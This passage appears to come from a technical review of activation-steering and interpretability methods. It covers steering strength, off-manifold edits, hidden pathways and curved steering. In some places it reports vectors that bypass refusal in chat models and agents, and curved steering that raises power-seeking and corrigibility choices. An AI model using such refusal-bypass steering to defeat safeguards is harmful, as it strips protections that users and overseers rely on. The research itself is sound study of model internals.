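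The pattern is consistent, but it implies only a small difference. If both pure directions break out at the same angle, an even mixture breaks out when $\sin\theta$ is larger by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$. For $p = 2.3$ this factor is 1.05, so the mixture needs about 5% more displacement. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones.

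An exponent above 2 doesn't establish that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with high exponents also found some that did not otherwise behave like features. The plateaus may reflect a general robustness learned in training rather than a mechanism for correcting errors.

### Null results at low strength

An edit that stays on the plateau will have almost no effect, whether or not the model uses the direction. A null result at low strength is therefore weak evidence that a feature can't control the output. A better test is to increase the strength until random directions, at the same angle, start to change the output. If the concept direction still has no effect on its concept at that point, the null result is much more informative.

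For claims about ordinary runs, however, a null result at low strength can be the relevant one. If replacing a feature's value with its value from a matched input doesn't change the output, then that natural difference is not sufficient to change the output on that prompt, even if a larger edit would. The feature may still contribute together with others, because two real inputs usually differ in many features at once, and those differences combined can change the output even when none of them would alone.

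### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the shape of the curves for additive steering in a simplified model. They divide the vocabulary into separate concepts, and each context contains words from only one. A word is more likely to come next if it shares a concept with the context, and the context affects its probability in no other way. Instead of layers, the model has a freely chosen vector for each context and one matrix that turns these vectors into logits. It has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is the difference between the average vectors of contexts with and without the target concept.

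Under these assumptions, steering changes every logit linearly. Let $M(w)$ be the average log-probability of word $w$ in the contexts with the concept, minus its average in those without. Then the steered probability satisfies

$$p_\alpha(w) \propto p_0(w)\,e^{\alpha M(w)}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(w) = M(w) - E_\alpha[M],$$

where $E_\alpha[M]$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. A word becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above this average. But steering shifts probability towards words with high $M$, so the average keeps rising and eventually overtakes every word except those with the highest $M$. The main theorem follows. Most words' probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall, and off-target words peak at a lower strength than target words. Target words with the highest $M$ keep rising, and off-target words with the lowest keep falling.

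The invented numbers below illustrate the formula for a vector meant to promote happiness.

| Strength | "happy" ($M=2$) | "glad" ($M=1$) | "table" ($M=0$) | "gloomy" ($M=-1$) | Both target words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

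An experimenter who tracks only "glad" would see the vector promote it at strength 2 and slightly suppress it at strength 5. At strength 1, the unrelated word "table" gains slightly more probability than "glad". The total probability of the target concept is easier to interpret because it rises throughout, and the paper proves that it follows an S-shaped curve. The curve starts slowly only because logits are converted to probabilities, since the model has no later layers that could create a plateau.

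The paper also proves that the average loss on the training data rises with the square of the strength when the strength is small. There is no linear term because a perfectly trained model already minimizes this loss. For real transformers with normalisation, the paper proves that when the added vector becomes very long, the logits stop depending on the prompt and reflect only the vector.

In tests on eleven language models, the probabilities of individual words rose and fell as predicted. The loss curved upwards around zero edit strength and levelled off at larger strengths. The concept's frequency in generated text mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In one exception, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated, which the simplified model can't represent.

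### Shapes in real models

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that could use tools or ask the user for help. Yap built vectors for five traits and tested each in 50 scenarios, mainly at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. The shapes differed between traits:

- Autonomy gave an inverted U. At strength 2, the average number of tool calls other than questions to the user rose from 0.30 to 2.10. The effect was about the same at 3, and above 5 the model made no calls at all.
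- Eagerness to use tools gave what Yap calls a phase transition. At strength 2, the model made no calls in 58% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering. At 3 it averaged 4.26 calls per scenario, up from 1.34, and 88% of them were web searches.
- Risk-taking and persistence gave pure suppression. The model asked the user fewer questions as strength increased, but didn't do anything else instead.

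Someone who tested the tool-use vector only at strength 2 would probably have concluded that it discourages tool use. But the evidence for a phase transition is weak, because the dip appears at only one strength and is a difference between 29 and 19 scenarios. Yap also treats the share of scenarios without tool calls as a sign of incoherence, but that share includes sensible answers that need no tools as well as broken output.

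Whether the model collapses depends on more than the size of the edit. At strength 3, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the residual stream's root-mean-square norm, and the model still made tool calls in 74% of scenarios. The deference vector at the same strength was smaller, at 10.2 times that norm, but the model made no tool calls.

Researchers who plot the target behaviour against edit strength should also plot what the edit damages. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured both for 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Their 15 measures include fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusal, and they tested most of the steering methods at 14 strengths. Damage generally grew with the target effect. Any activation-steering method that made the model express the target concept more strongly than a well-written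 prompt did also caused more damage overall.

Some weak edits improved scores unrelated to the target. To check whether any small disturbance would do this, Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of the edits and measured general knowledge again in the smaller model. The gains disappeared or became losses, so they depended on the direction of the edit. These gains don't contradict the theorem about rising loss, because it concerns the average over all training data, not performance on a single test.

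Reversing the sign is a useful control for any additive edit. Half the difference between the effects at $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is the part that depends on the sign, and half their sum is the part that both edits share. If adding a vector lowers accuracy by 10 points and subtracting it lowers accuracy by 8, the shared loss is 9 points and the sign-dependent part is 1 point.

### Potency and efficacy

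Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, which is how little of it produces an effect, from its efficacy, which is how large the effect can become. The same distinction applies to edits, and a comparison at one strength can't separate the two. Suppose a vector at strength 4 has an effect of 0.50 in one setting and 0.25 in another. The second setting may have half the maximum effect, or it may have the same maximum but need a higher strength to approach it. For example, suppose the effect at strength $\alpha$ is $C\alpha^2/(\alpha^2 + m^2)$, where $C$ is the maximum effect and $m$ is the strength that produces half of it. If $C = 1$ and $m = 4$ in the first setting, the second result fits both $C = 0.5$ with $m = 4$ and $C = 1$ with $m = 6.9$. At strength 20, the ratio of the second setting's effect to the first's would be 0.50 with the former values and 0.93 with the latter.

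*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows that this ambiguity affects real comparisons. The study added vectors that induce or bypass refusal, in ordinary chat and in an agent that reasons and calls tools over several turns. Researchers often summarise such a comparison by dividing the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at a single strength. Pinto instead measured whole curves of effect against strength and fitted the midpoint of each, the strength that gives half the maximum effect.

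| Model and aim | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Range of the ratio, agent to chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07–1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91–2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84–10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87–2.61 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59–3.88 |

In all five cases, the agent seemed more responsive than chat at some strengths and less responsive at others. A ratio near 1 did not mean that the settings were alike. When inducing refusal, the ratio was 1.00 for Llama at strength 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at strength 53, although the agent needed more steering than chat in Llama and less in Qwen. Llama is the only model in which the agent needed more, and the confidence interval for that shift includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths. The main result doesn't depend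 on Llama, because the ratio also varies with strength in the other models.

The fitted ceilings in chat and in the agent differed by at most 0.012, which suggests that mainly potency changed. Pinto avoids concluding that efficacy was equal. When the aim is to bypass refusal, the effect reaches its ceiling when no refusals remain, so the ceiling partly depends on how often the model refused to begin with.

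Even a whole curve can mislead if it includes strengths at which the model's outputs become incoherent. When Pinto induced refusal in OLMo-2-7B as an agent, the response was 0.995 at strength 30 but −0.005 at strength 43, where only 1% of the outputs were coherent. The fitted curve mainly captured this collapse, which put its midpoint at 37.1 and made the agent appear to need 20.4 more units of steering than chat. Based on where the measured responses crossed one half, it appeared to need 3.6 fewer. Pinto excluded this case, and in general required at least five strengths that span at least a fourfold range and include the midpoint.

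### Matching strengths across forms

To compare two forms of edit, we have to decide what makes them equally strong. The simplest measure is the length of the change to the activation. But if both forms act along the same direction, matching the signed change on every input would make them the same edit. We can instead match the root-mean-square change over many inputs. Doubling changes $z$ by 4 on input A and 0 on input B, a root-mean-square change of 2.83. Adding 2.83 to $z$ on both inputs is an equally large edit by this measure. With the original layer, however, adding raises the readings by 2.83 and 1.83, while doubling raises them by 4 and 0.

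*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) compares different vectors at the same length. It reports the share of prompts that change at any strength separately from the lowest strength that works. Length is less comparable between models, because typical activation lengths differ. In Pinto's six usable cases, which include Gemma-3-12B, the largest chat midpoint was 479 times the smallest. Dividing each midpoint by its model's typical activation length reduced that ratio to 22.

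Matching edits by angle suits models that normalise their activations, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim match their rotations this way. But removing a direction can turn an activation only by a limited angle. If an activation has a cosine of 0.1 with a direction, projecting the direction out turns the activation by only 5.7 degrees. Removal along that direction cannot match a steering edit that turns the activation by 30 degrees, so a fair comparison has to use weaker steering. Equal angles can also have very unequal effects. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's tests, the most responsive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive by one measure.

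We can avoid this inequality by matching how much the edits change the model's output. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, did this when comparing eight ways of learning sparse features. For each method, they tried a range of strengths on separate development texts and interpolated to find the strength that changed the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of 0.05 per token. They then compared how far the methods shifted sentiment and truthfulness on new examples. They measured changes against each method's own unsteered reconstruction, so reconstruction errors did not count as part of the edit.

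Comparing edits that change the output by the same total amount is a good way to test which edit is more specific to a concept. It is unsuitable for testing whether a feature matters, because a feature with little influence needs a much larger edit to produce the same change, and that edit may take it far outside its natural range. Kaneko and colleagues also note that equal changes in the output don't guarantee equally specific effects or similar changes to the activations.

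Matching edits by loss equalises the harm they do rather than the total change they make. Chalnev and colleagues matched their steering vectors this way, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest maximising the target concept while keeping the loss below a limit. Matching by loss works best at intermediate strengths. If the loss rises with the square of the strength, halving the strength leaves only a quarter of the increase, so weak edits are hard to tell apart by their loss. At very high strengths the loss levels off, and very different edits can again have nearly the same loss.

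The ranking of two edits matched at one strength can reverse at another, as it did for the agent and chat in Pinto's curves. Kaneko and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison at KL divergences of 0.01 and 0.10 per token, and the ranking of methods stayed the same.

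## Edits that produce activations no input produces

Two equally strong edits can differ in how closely the resulting activations resemble ordinary ones. An activation is off-manifold if it is unlike any that real inputs produce, and later layers may respond to it in ways they never respond to real inputs. In the toy examples, we could usually recognise an abnormal value by comparing it with the natural range of a single feature. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, and an edit can keep every entry within its natural range while producing a combination that never occurs.

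### Exact matches

Almost every steering edit produces an activation that no input exactly reproduces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove this for adding a vector at every token. Only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, so their activations are isolated points, and adding a vector almost never moves one exactly onto another. The proof covers random vectors and differences between average activations. An experimenter can choose a vector that reproduces another prompt's activation at one token, but the two runs then almost surely diverge at the next. Searches in three language models also found no prompt that reproduced the steered activations.

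Mishra and colleagues warn that steering a model into harmful behaviour therefore doesn't show that a user could cause the same behaviour with a prompt. Their warning is reasonable, but the theorem is a weak argument against using steering to study a model. It concerns only whether an activation exactly matches one that some input produces, so it applies equally to a steering vector too small to change any output. On an activation plateau, a slightly abnormal activation has almost the same effect as a natural one. The usefulness of steering for studying a model depends on how far the edit moves activations from natural ones and whether later layers respond to the difference.

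### Swapping natural values

Using only values copied from real inputs does not avoid the problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show this with activations that fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on the edge. Taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, and

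$$\lVert (r, r)\rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2},$$

which is 41% further from the centre than any natural activation. Most swaps are less extreme. If both activations come from random places in the disc, only about 9% of swaps land outside it.

Grant and colleagues also prove that swapping entries between natural activations always gives another natural activation only if the natural activations include every combination of values their entries can take. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. The condition fails when features are correlated. If two features are always equal, copying a 4 into one of them on an input where both are 0 gives $(4, 0)$, which no input produces.

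They measured how often this happens with three common edits in language models. Mean-difference patching steers the model by adding a difference of averages to an activation. SAE reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's output without adding back the error. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of directions so that swapping the part of an activation along them changes the output in a chosen way.

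The mean-difference and SAE tests used Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the DAS test used a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural activations by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set must move on average to form the other. For all three edits, this distance was larger than between two sets of natural activations. This is unsurprising for SAE reconstruction, which loses part of every activation. They stress that the result shows only that divergence is common, and doesn't imply that conclusions from these edits are wrong.

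### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence, which Grant and colleagues call harmless, has no effect on later computation. If the next layer multiplies the activation $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, any change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ leaves the result unchanged, however abnormal $x + v$ is. Similarly, suppose two features always have equal values and later layers use only the sign of the second. Changing $(4, 4)$ to $(4, 1)$ produces a combination that no input produces, but the output stays the same.

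They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. In their example, the activation has four entries and feeds three units:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5),\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5),\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4). \end{aligned}$$

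The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive, and to class B otherwise. The mean-difference edit from B to A adds $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

| Input | Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
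| First B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes the class of both B inputs, as intended. On the first, the whole effect comes from $u_3$, which no natural input activates. On the second, it comes from $u_1$, which the first A input also activates. An experimenter could not distinguish these cases from the output alone.

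Grant and colleagues suggest checking such results by moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. In this example, the move gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, where all three units are zero, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from divergence. But this point is the average of the two A activations, and the network doesn't assign it to class A. The check therefore also cancels the effect on the second B input, even though that effect came through a unit that is active in class A. A mixture of natural activations can itself be unnatural, a problem mean ablation shares.

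An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts, so testing it on one kind of prompt can miss them. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context signal that supports a third class, C. With the signal at 0.5, the network still classifies the edited first B input as A. At 0.8, it classifies that input as C, because $u_3$ also supports C. It would not classify any unedited input as C at that level.

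Whether a hidden pathway matters depends on the claim, since it undermines evidence of use but not of control.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had argued earlier that hidden pathways are a particular risk when researchers swap the value along a single direction. Their construction combines two directions. The disconnected direction tracks the concept, but no later layer reads it. The dormant direction can change the output, but has the same value on both inputs. The patched direction lies halfway between them:

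$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

Suppose the values along the disconnected and dormant directions are $(4, 0)$ on input A and $(0, 0)$ on input B. The projections on $v$ are $4/\sqrt2$ and 0, so copying A's projection into B changes B's activation to $(2, 2)$. The change along the disconnected direction has no effect, but the change along the dormant direction activates the dormant pathway. The output then changes as if $v$ encoded the concept, although the dormant value is 0 on both natural inputs. Copying A's whole activation into B gives $(4, 0)$ and has no effect. An effect from patching one direction but not the whole component therefore suggests a dormant pathway.

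Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in the task of choosing between two names. They used DAS to find a direction inside an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that seemed to encode a name's position, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing. They argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature. An MLP layer's internal activation usually has several times as many entries as the residual stream, so it has many disconnected directions, along which changes cancel out before they reach the stream.

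Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple change in the layer's weights. Such a change can alter the fact a model outputs by activating a dormant pathway, even if the layer never stored that fact. This would explain why other researchers found that fact editing works about as well in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, objects that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. The objection is serious because a real feature's direction may well include a part that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is therefore more about how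 often the construction explains a successful experiment than about whether it is possible.

In the same naming task, Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a direction that other experiments confirmed the model uses. They think patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to illusions than patching inside MLP layers.

### Planting hidden pathways in language models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B to create cases where this is known. The two tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

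Each planted unit reads the input $x$ of a later MLP layer along a direction $u$ and outputs

$$a = \max(0,\; u\cdot x - b).$$

Liu and Chen set $b$ above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but an edit that pushes $u \cdot x$ past $b$ activates it. Of the 24 units they planted at a time, 12 read directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit can activate them by overshooting. The other 12 read directions along which natural activations hardly vary.

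The planted pathways come in four versions. Three produce abnormal activity in individual neurons. One of these adds new neurons, another pushes one existing neuron outside its usual range, and the third does the same to 64. The fourth version acts through 128 existing neurons but keeps each within its usual range, so only the combination is abnormal.

Liu and Chen compared the output with the pathway on and off for 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-activation swaps, mean-difference edits and several kinds of DAS. They call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it gives the intended answer only with the pathway on. They also tested whether various scores could identify these cases without that comparison. The table gives the probability that a wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Each range covers all four models and both tasks.

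| Planted pathway | Distance from natural activations | Clamping later neurons | Projecting, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| New neurons | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons, all in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance at the edited site was a poor guide to whether a successful intervention used the right mechanism. On the gender task it scored 0.21–0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small changes decide the answer, while the natural mechanism often needs larger ones. This reversal partly reflects how strong they made the pathways, so it might not occur with naturally occurring pathways. The result still shows that a small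 distance doesn't guarantee the right mechanism. Distance was better at identifying interventions in which the pathway supplied more than half of the preference for the chosen answer, scoring 0.53–0.84 among all interventions, successful or not.

The clamping test instead reruns the edited model while keeping each MLP neuron in later layers within the range it has on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. If much of the preference for that answer disappears, the edit depended on abnormal activity. The test works well for the three visible kinds of pathway, but these cases favor it because the new neurons are always zero on natural inputs. Clamping them is therefore nearly the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. They treat these cases mainly as a sanity check.

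Pathways that keep every neuron in range are the harder test. Clamping scored only 0.39–0.70 on these in the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones before clamping raised the scores to 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. On the gender task, the combined method scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2.

### Optimised edits and unmodified models

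DAS searches for any direction that produces the intended answer, so it can find one that works through a hidden pathway. When Liu and Chen trained DAS with visible pathways present, 81–100% of its successes on the gender task depended mainly on those pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. They suggest that DAS makes little use of planted pathways when the natural signal is strong, as it is for GPT-2 on this task.

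In another experiment, DAS was trained without access to the 32 directions of greatest natural variation or the direction that ordinary DAS had found. On the gender task with visible pathways, this restricted version still succeeded on 8–26% of examples, and 76–100% of these successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. A high success rate for a learned direction is therefore poor evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

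In GPT-2, penalising abnormal activity in later layers during training made ordinary DAS less dependent on the planted pathways. On the gender task with visible pathways, the share of successes that depended on them fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But with the same penalty, restricted DAS succeeded less often, and 92–100% of its remaining successes still used the planted pathways. Grant and colleagues also trained DAS to keep edited activations close to natural ones, but at the edited site rather than in later layers. This reduced divergence without lowering accuracy, though they acknowledge that it can't rule out hidden pathways.

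Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to unmodified models. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping reduced the preference for the intended answer by more than the typical preference between the two answers on natural inputs. For whole-activation swaps, mean-difference edits and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task. Some mean-difference edits were as large as five times the difference between the group averages, so even large edits rarely relied on neurons outside their usual ranges.

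Restricted DAS in Qwen was the exception. When it had to avoid only the main direction of variation and the ordinary DAS direction, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task (about 32%) were suspicious. All 49 came from edits at the last token that pushed ordinarily active neurons beyond their usual range, rather than activating dormant ones. With 32 main directions excluded, the count fell to 2 of 55. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes with one main direction excluded was suspicious, so the search there probably found genuine information outside the main direction.

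These results support the view that dormant pathways rarely explain successful edits, but they don't settle the dispute. Liu and Chen edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues already expected fewer illusions than inside MLP layers. In models with planted pathways, the test caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes for visible pathways but at most 2.6% for in-range ones. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention. A low rate of suspicious successes is therefore much stronger evidence against visible MLP pathways than against other wrong mechanisms.

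### Steering along a curve

Natural activations often lie along curves, so steering in a straight line between two of them can produce activations that no input produces. Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week lie in order, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes about 0.22 from the centre, where no day's activations lie. Steering around the circle instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

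Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared these two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. At layer 28, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve was a loop for days and months and open for letters and ages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along either the curve or the straight line between two averages.

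Steering along the curve moved the model's answers through the intermediate days in order. When the steering followed the straight line instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's unedited output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it.

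| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The two routes start and end at the same activations, so the model's output at the endpoint is the same for both. The activations in between differ, and an experimenter who used only the straight line might conclude that the model doesn't arrange the days in order. Staying on the curve can therefore change a conclusion about how the model represents a concept, as well as make the outputs more natural.

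The ordered answers are partly built into the method. Wurgaft and colleagues drew the curve through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect activations near those points to produce those answers. The reverse experiment is better evidence. They chose a natural sequence of output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.78 against 0.23 for letters. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

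These tasks suit curves because the concepts have a known order and are themselves the answers. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests curved steering on behaviours with no obvious order, such as power-seeking. It uses kernel principal component analysis to describe activations in curved coordinates, adds a fixed step in those coordinates, and converts the result back. It also restores the part of each activation that the coordinates don't capture. Because the coordinates are curved, the same step can change different activations by different amounts and in different directions.

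The table gives the increase in the probability of choosing the target behaviour in multiple-choice questions, in percentage points.

| Model and path | Power-seeking | Self-awareness | Wealth-seeking | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, straight | 16 | 14 | 15 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, curved | 47 | 24 | 28 | 17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, straight | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, curved | 14.9 | 25.4 | 6.7 | 93.4 |

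In Phi, the choice between straight-line and curved steering would reverse the conclusion about whether corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) can be steered at all. But it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the shape of the path. Straight-line steering raised scores for humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness in Phi's free-form answers by 61–90 points out of 100, so its tiny effects on the multiple-choice questions could mean that the edits there were too weak. Curved steering was also not consistently better on free-form answers. In Llama, it raised rudeness by only 26.1 points, compared with 85.7 for straight-line steering.

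Raval and colleagues used artificial data to test whether their edits stay closer to natural activations. When the curvature was high, curved steering strayed about a third as far as straight-line steering. The language-model results don't show that staying closer caused curved steering's stronger effects. Some of the improvement could come from using a vector that varies with the activation, because such a vector carries information about the input, as a varying steering coefficient does.

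Other studies suggest that curved paths help most with intermediate states. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, moved between pairs of personas along paths through the activations of about 2,000 others. The intermediate personas were more coherent than those on straight lines, mainly where the two paths differed most. Better output doesn't by itself show that the model ordinarily moves between personas along such paths.

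An intervention can also be better at reaching the intended answer but produce less natural outputs along the way, which an experimenter who checked only the final answer would miss. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learned curved paths for the same four tasks as Wurgaft and colleagues, without labelling each prompt or specifying the order of the answers. Their method reached the target answer on all four tasks, with a higher probability than either the straight line or the fitted curve. Its outputs along the way were more natural for days and months but less natural for letters and ages.

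## One feature tested by several edits

Published comparisons of edits often change the feature, the prompts or the output measure along with the form of the edit. Che and Li avoided much of this problem by applying several edits to the same published features and comparing most of the effects with the difference between ordinary inputs.

Their main features come from *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, who tested Gemma 2 2B on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched public SAEs for features that separate the two groups at the last token of the name. One feature fired mostly on known entities and another mostly on unknown ones, across all four types.

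The chat version of the model sometimes abstains, either by declining to answer or by saying it doesn't know. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity feature's decoder vector, the model abstained on nearly all questions about unknown entities. They added the vector at a strength of 400–550, about twice the length of the residual stream at that layer.

### Steering compared with natural values

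Che and Li first repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities. They added the vector at a strength of 400 from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. They used a language model to detect abstention, after checking its labels against two people's on 574 answers. Under the original rule, which searches for set phrases, the steered rate would have been 92%.

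On another 400 questions, they set the feature to a fixed value only at the last token of the name. They tested two values, the 95th percentile of the feature's unedited values and the value that the published steering reaches. The highest unedited value on these questions was 31.7.

| Edit at one token | Median value of the feature | Abstention | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
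| None | 4.8 | 37.0% | |
| High natural value | 15.5 | 38.5% | +1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| Value reached by steering | 116.9 | 49.0% | +12.0 |

They conclude that the feature barely affects abstention within its natural range. That is right for this token, but the natural edit was only about 11 units, compared with 112 for the other edit. If the effect were proportional to the size of the edit, the natural edit would have added 1.1 points, which is close to the measured 1.5. The experiment therefore gives no sign of a threshold at the edge of the natural range, or of a different mechanism operating beyond it.

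In a check of whether an edit within the natural range can have a large effect, setting a refusal direction to its average value on prompts that instruct the model to refuse raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts. However, this edit was made at the last token of the prompt, right before the answer, so the result doesn't show that the test is equally sensitive at the end of a name.

The known-entity feature had a cleaner test. A question can name a game as "Battlefield Play4Free" or as "BFP4F", and on 500 such pairs the more common name raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the feature's value. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name's last token into the prompt with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so nearly all of the advantage passes through that site. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.0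 to 1.6), which is good evidence that the feature alone doesn't carry the advantage.

### Installation, removal and rescue

In the entity tests, input A, which shows the behaviour, is a question about an unknown entity, and input B is a matched question of the same type about a known one. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the feature's natural values, and let $Y(A, z)$ be the behaviour on A when the experimenter sets the feature to $z$. The natural contrast is the average difference between the unedited inputs:

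$$\Delta = E[Y(A, z_A) - Y(B, z_B)].$$

Che and Li express the effects of installation (copying A's value into B) and removal (the reverse) as fractions of the natural contrast:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{E[Y(B, z_A) - Y(B, z_B)]}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{E[Y(A, z_A) - Y(A, z_B)]}{\Delta}.$$

Downstream rescue starts with an edit to A at an earlier point in the model, chosen to change both the feature and the behaviour. The experimenter then restores the feature to $z_A$ while the earlier edit stays in place. If $Y_U$ is the behaviour with only the earlier edit and $Y_{U+R}$ is the behaviour after restoration, the fraction rescued is

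$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{E[Y_{U+R} - Y_U]}{E[Y(A, z_A) - Y_U]}.$$

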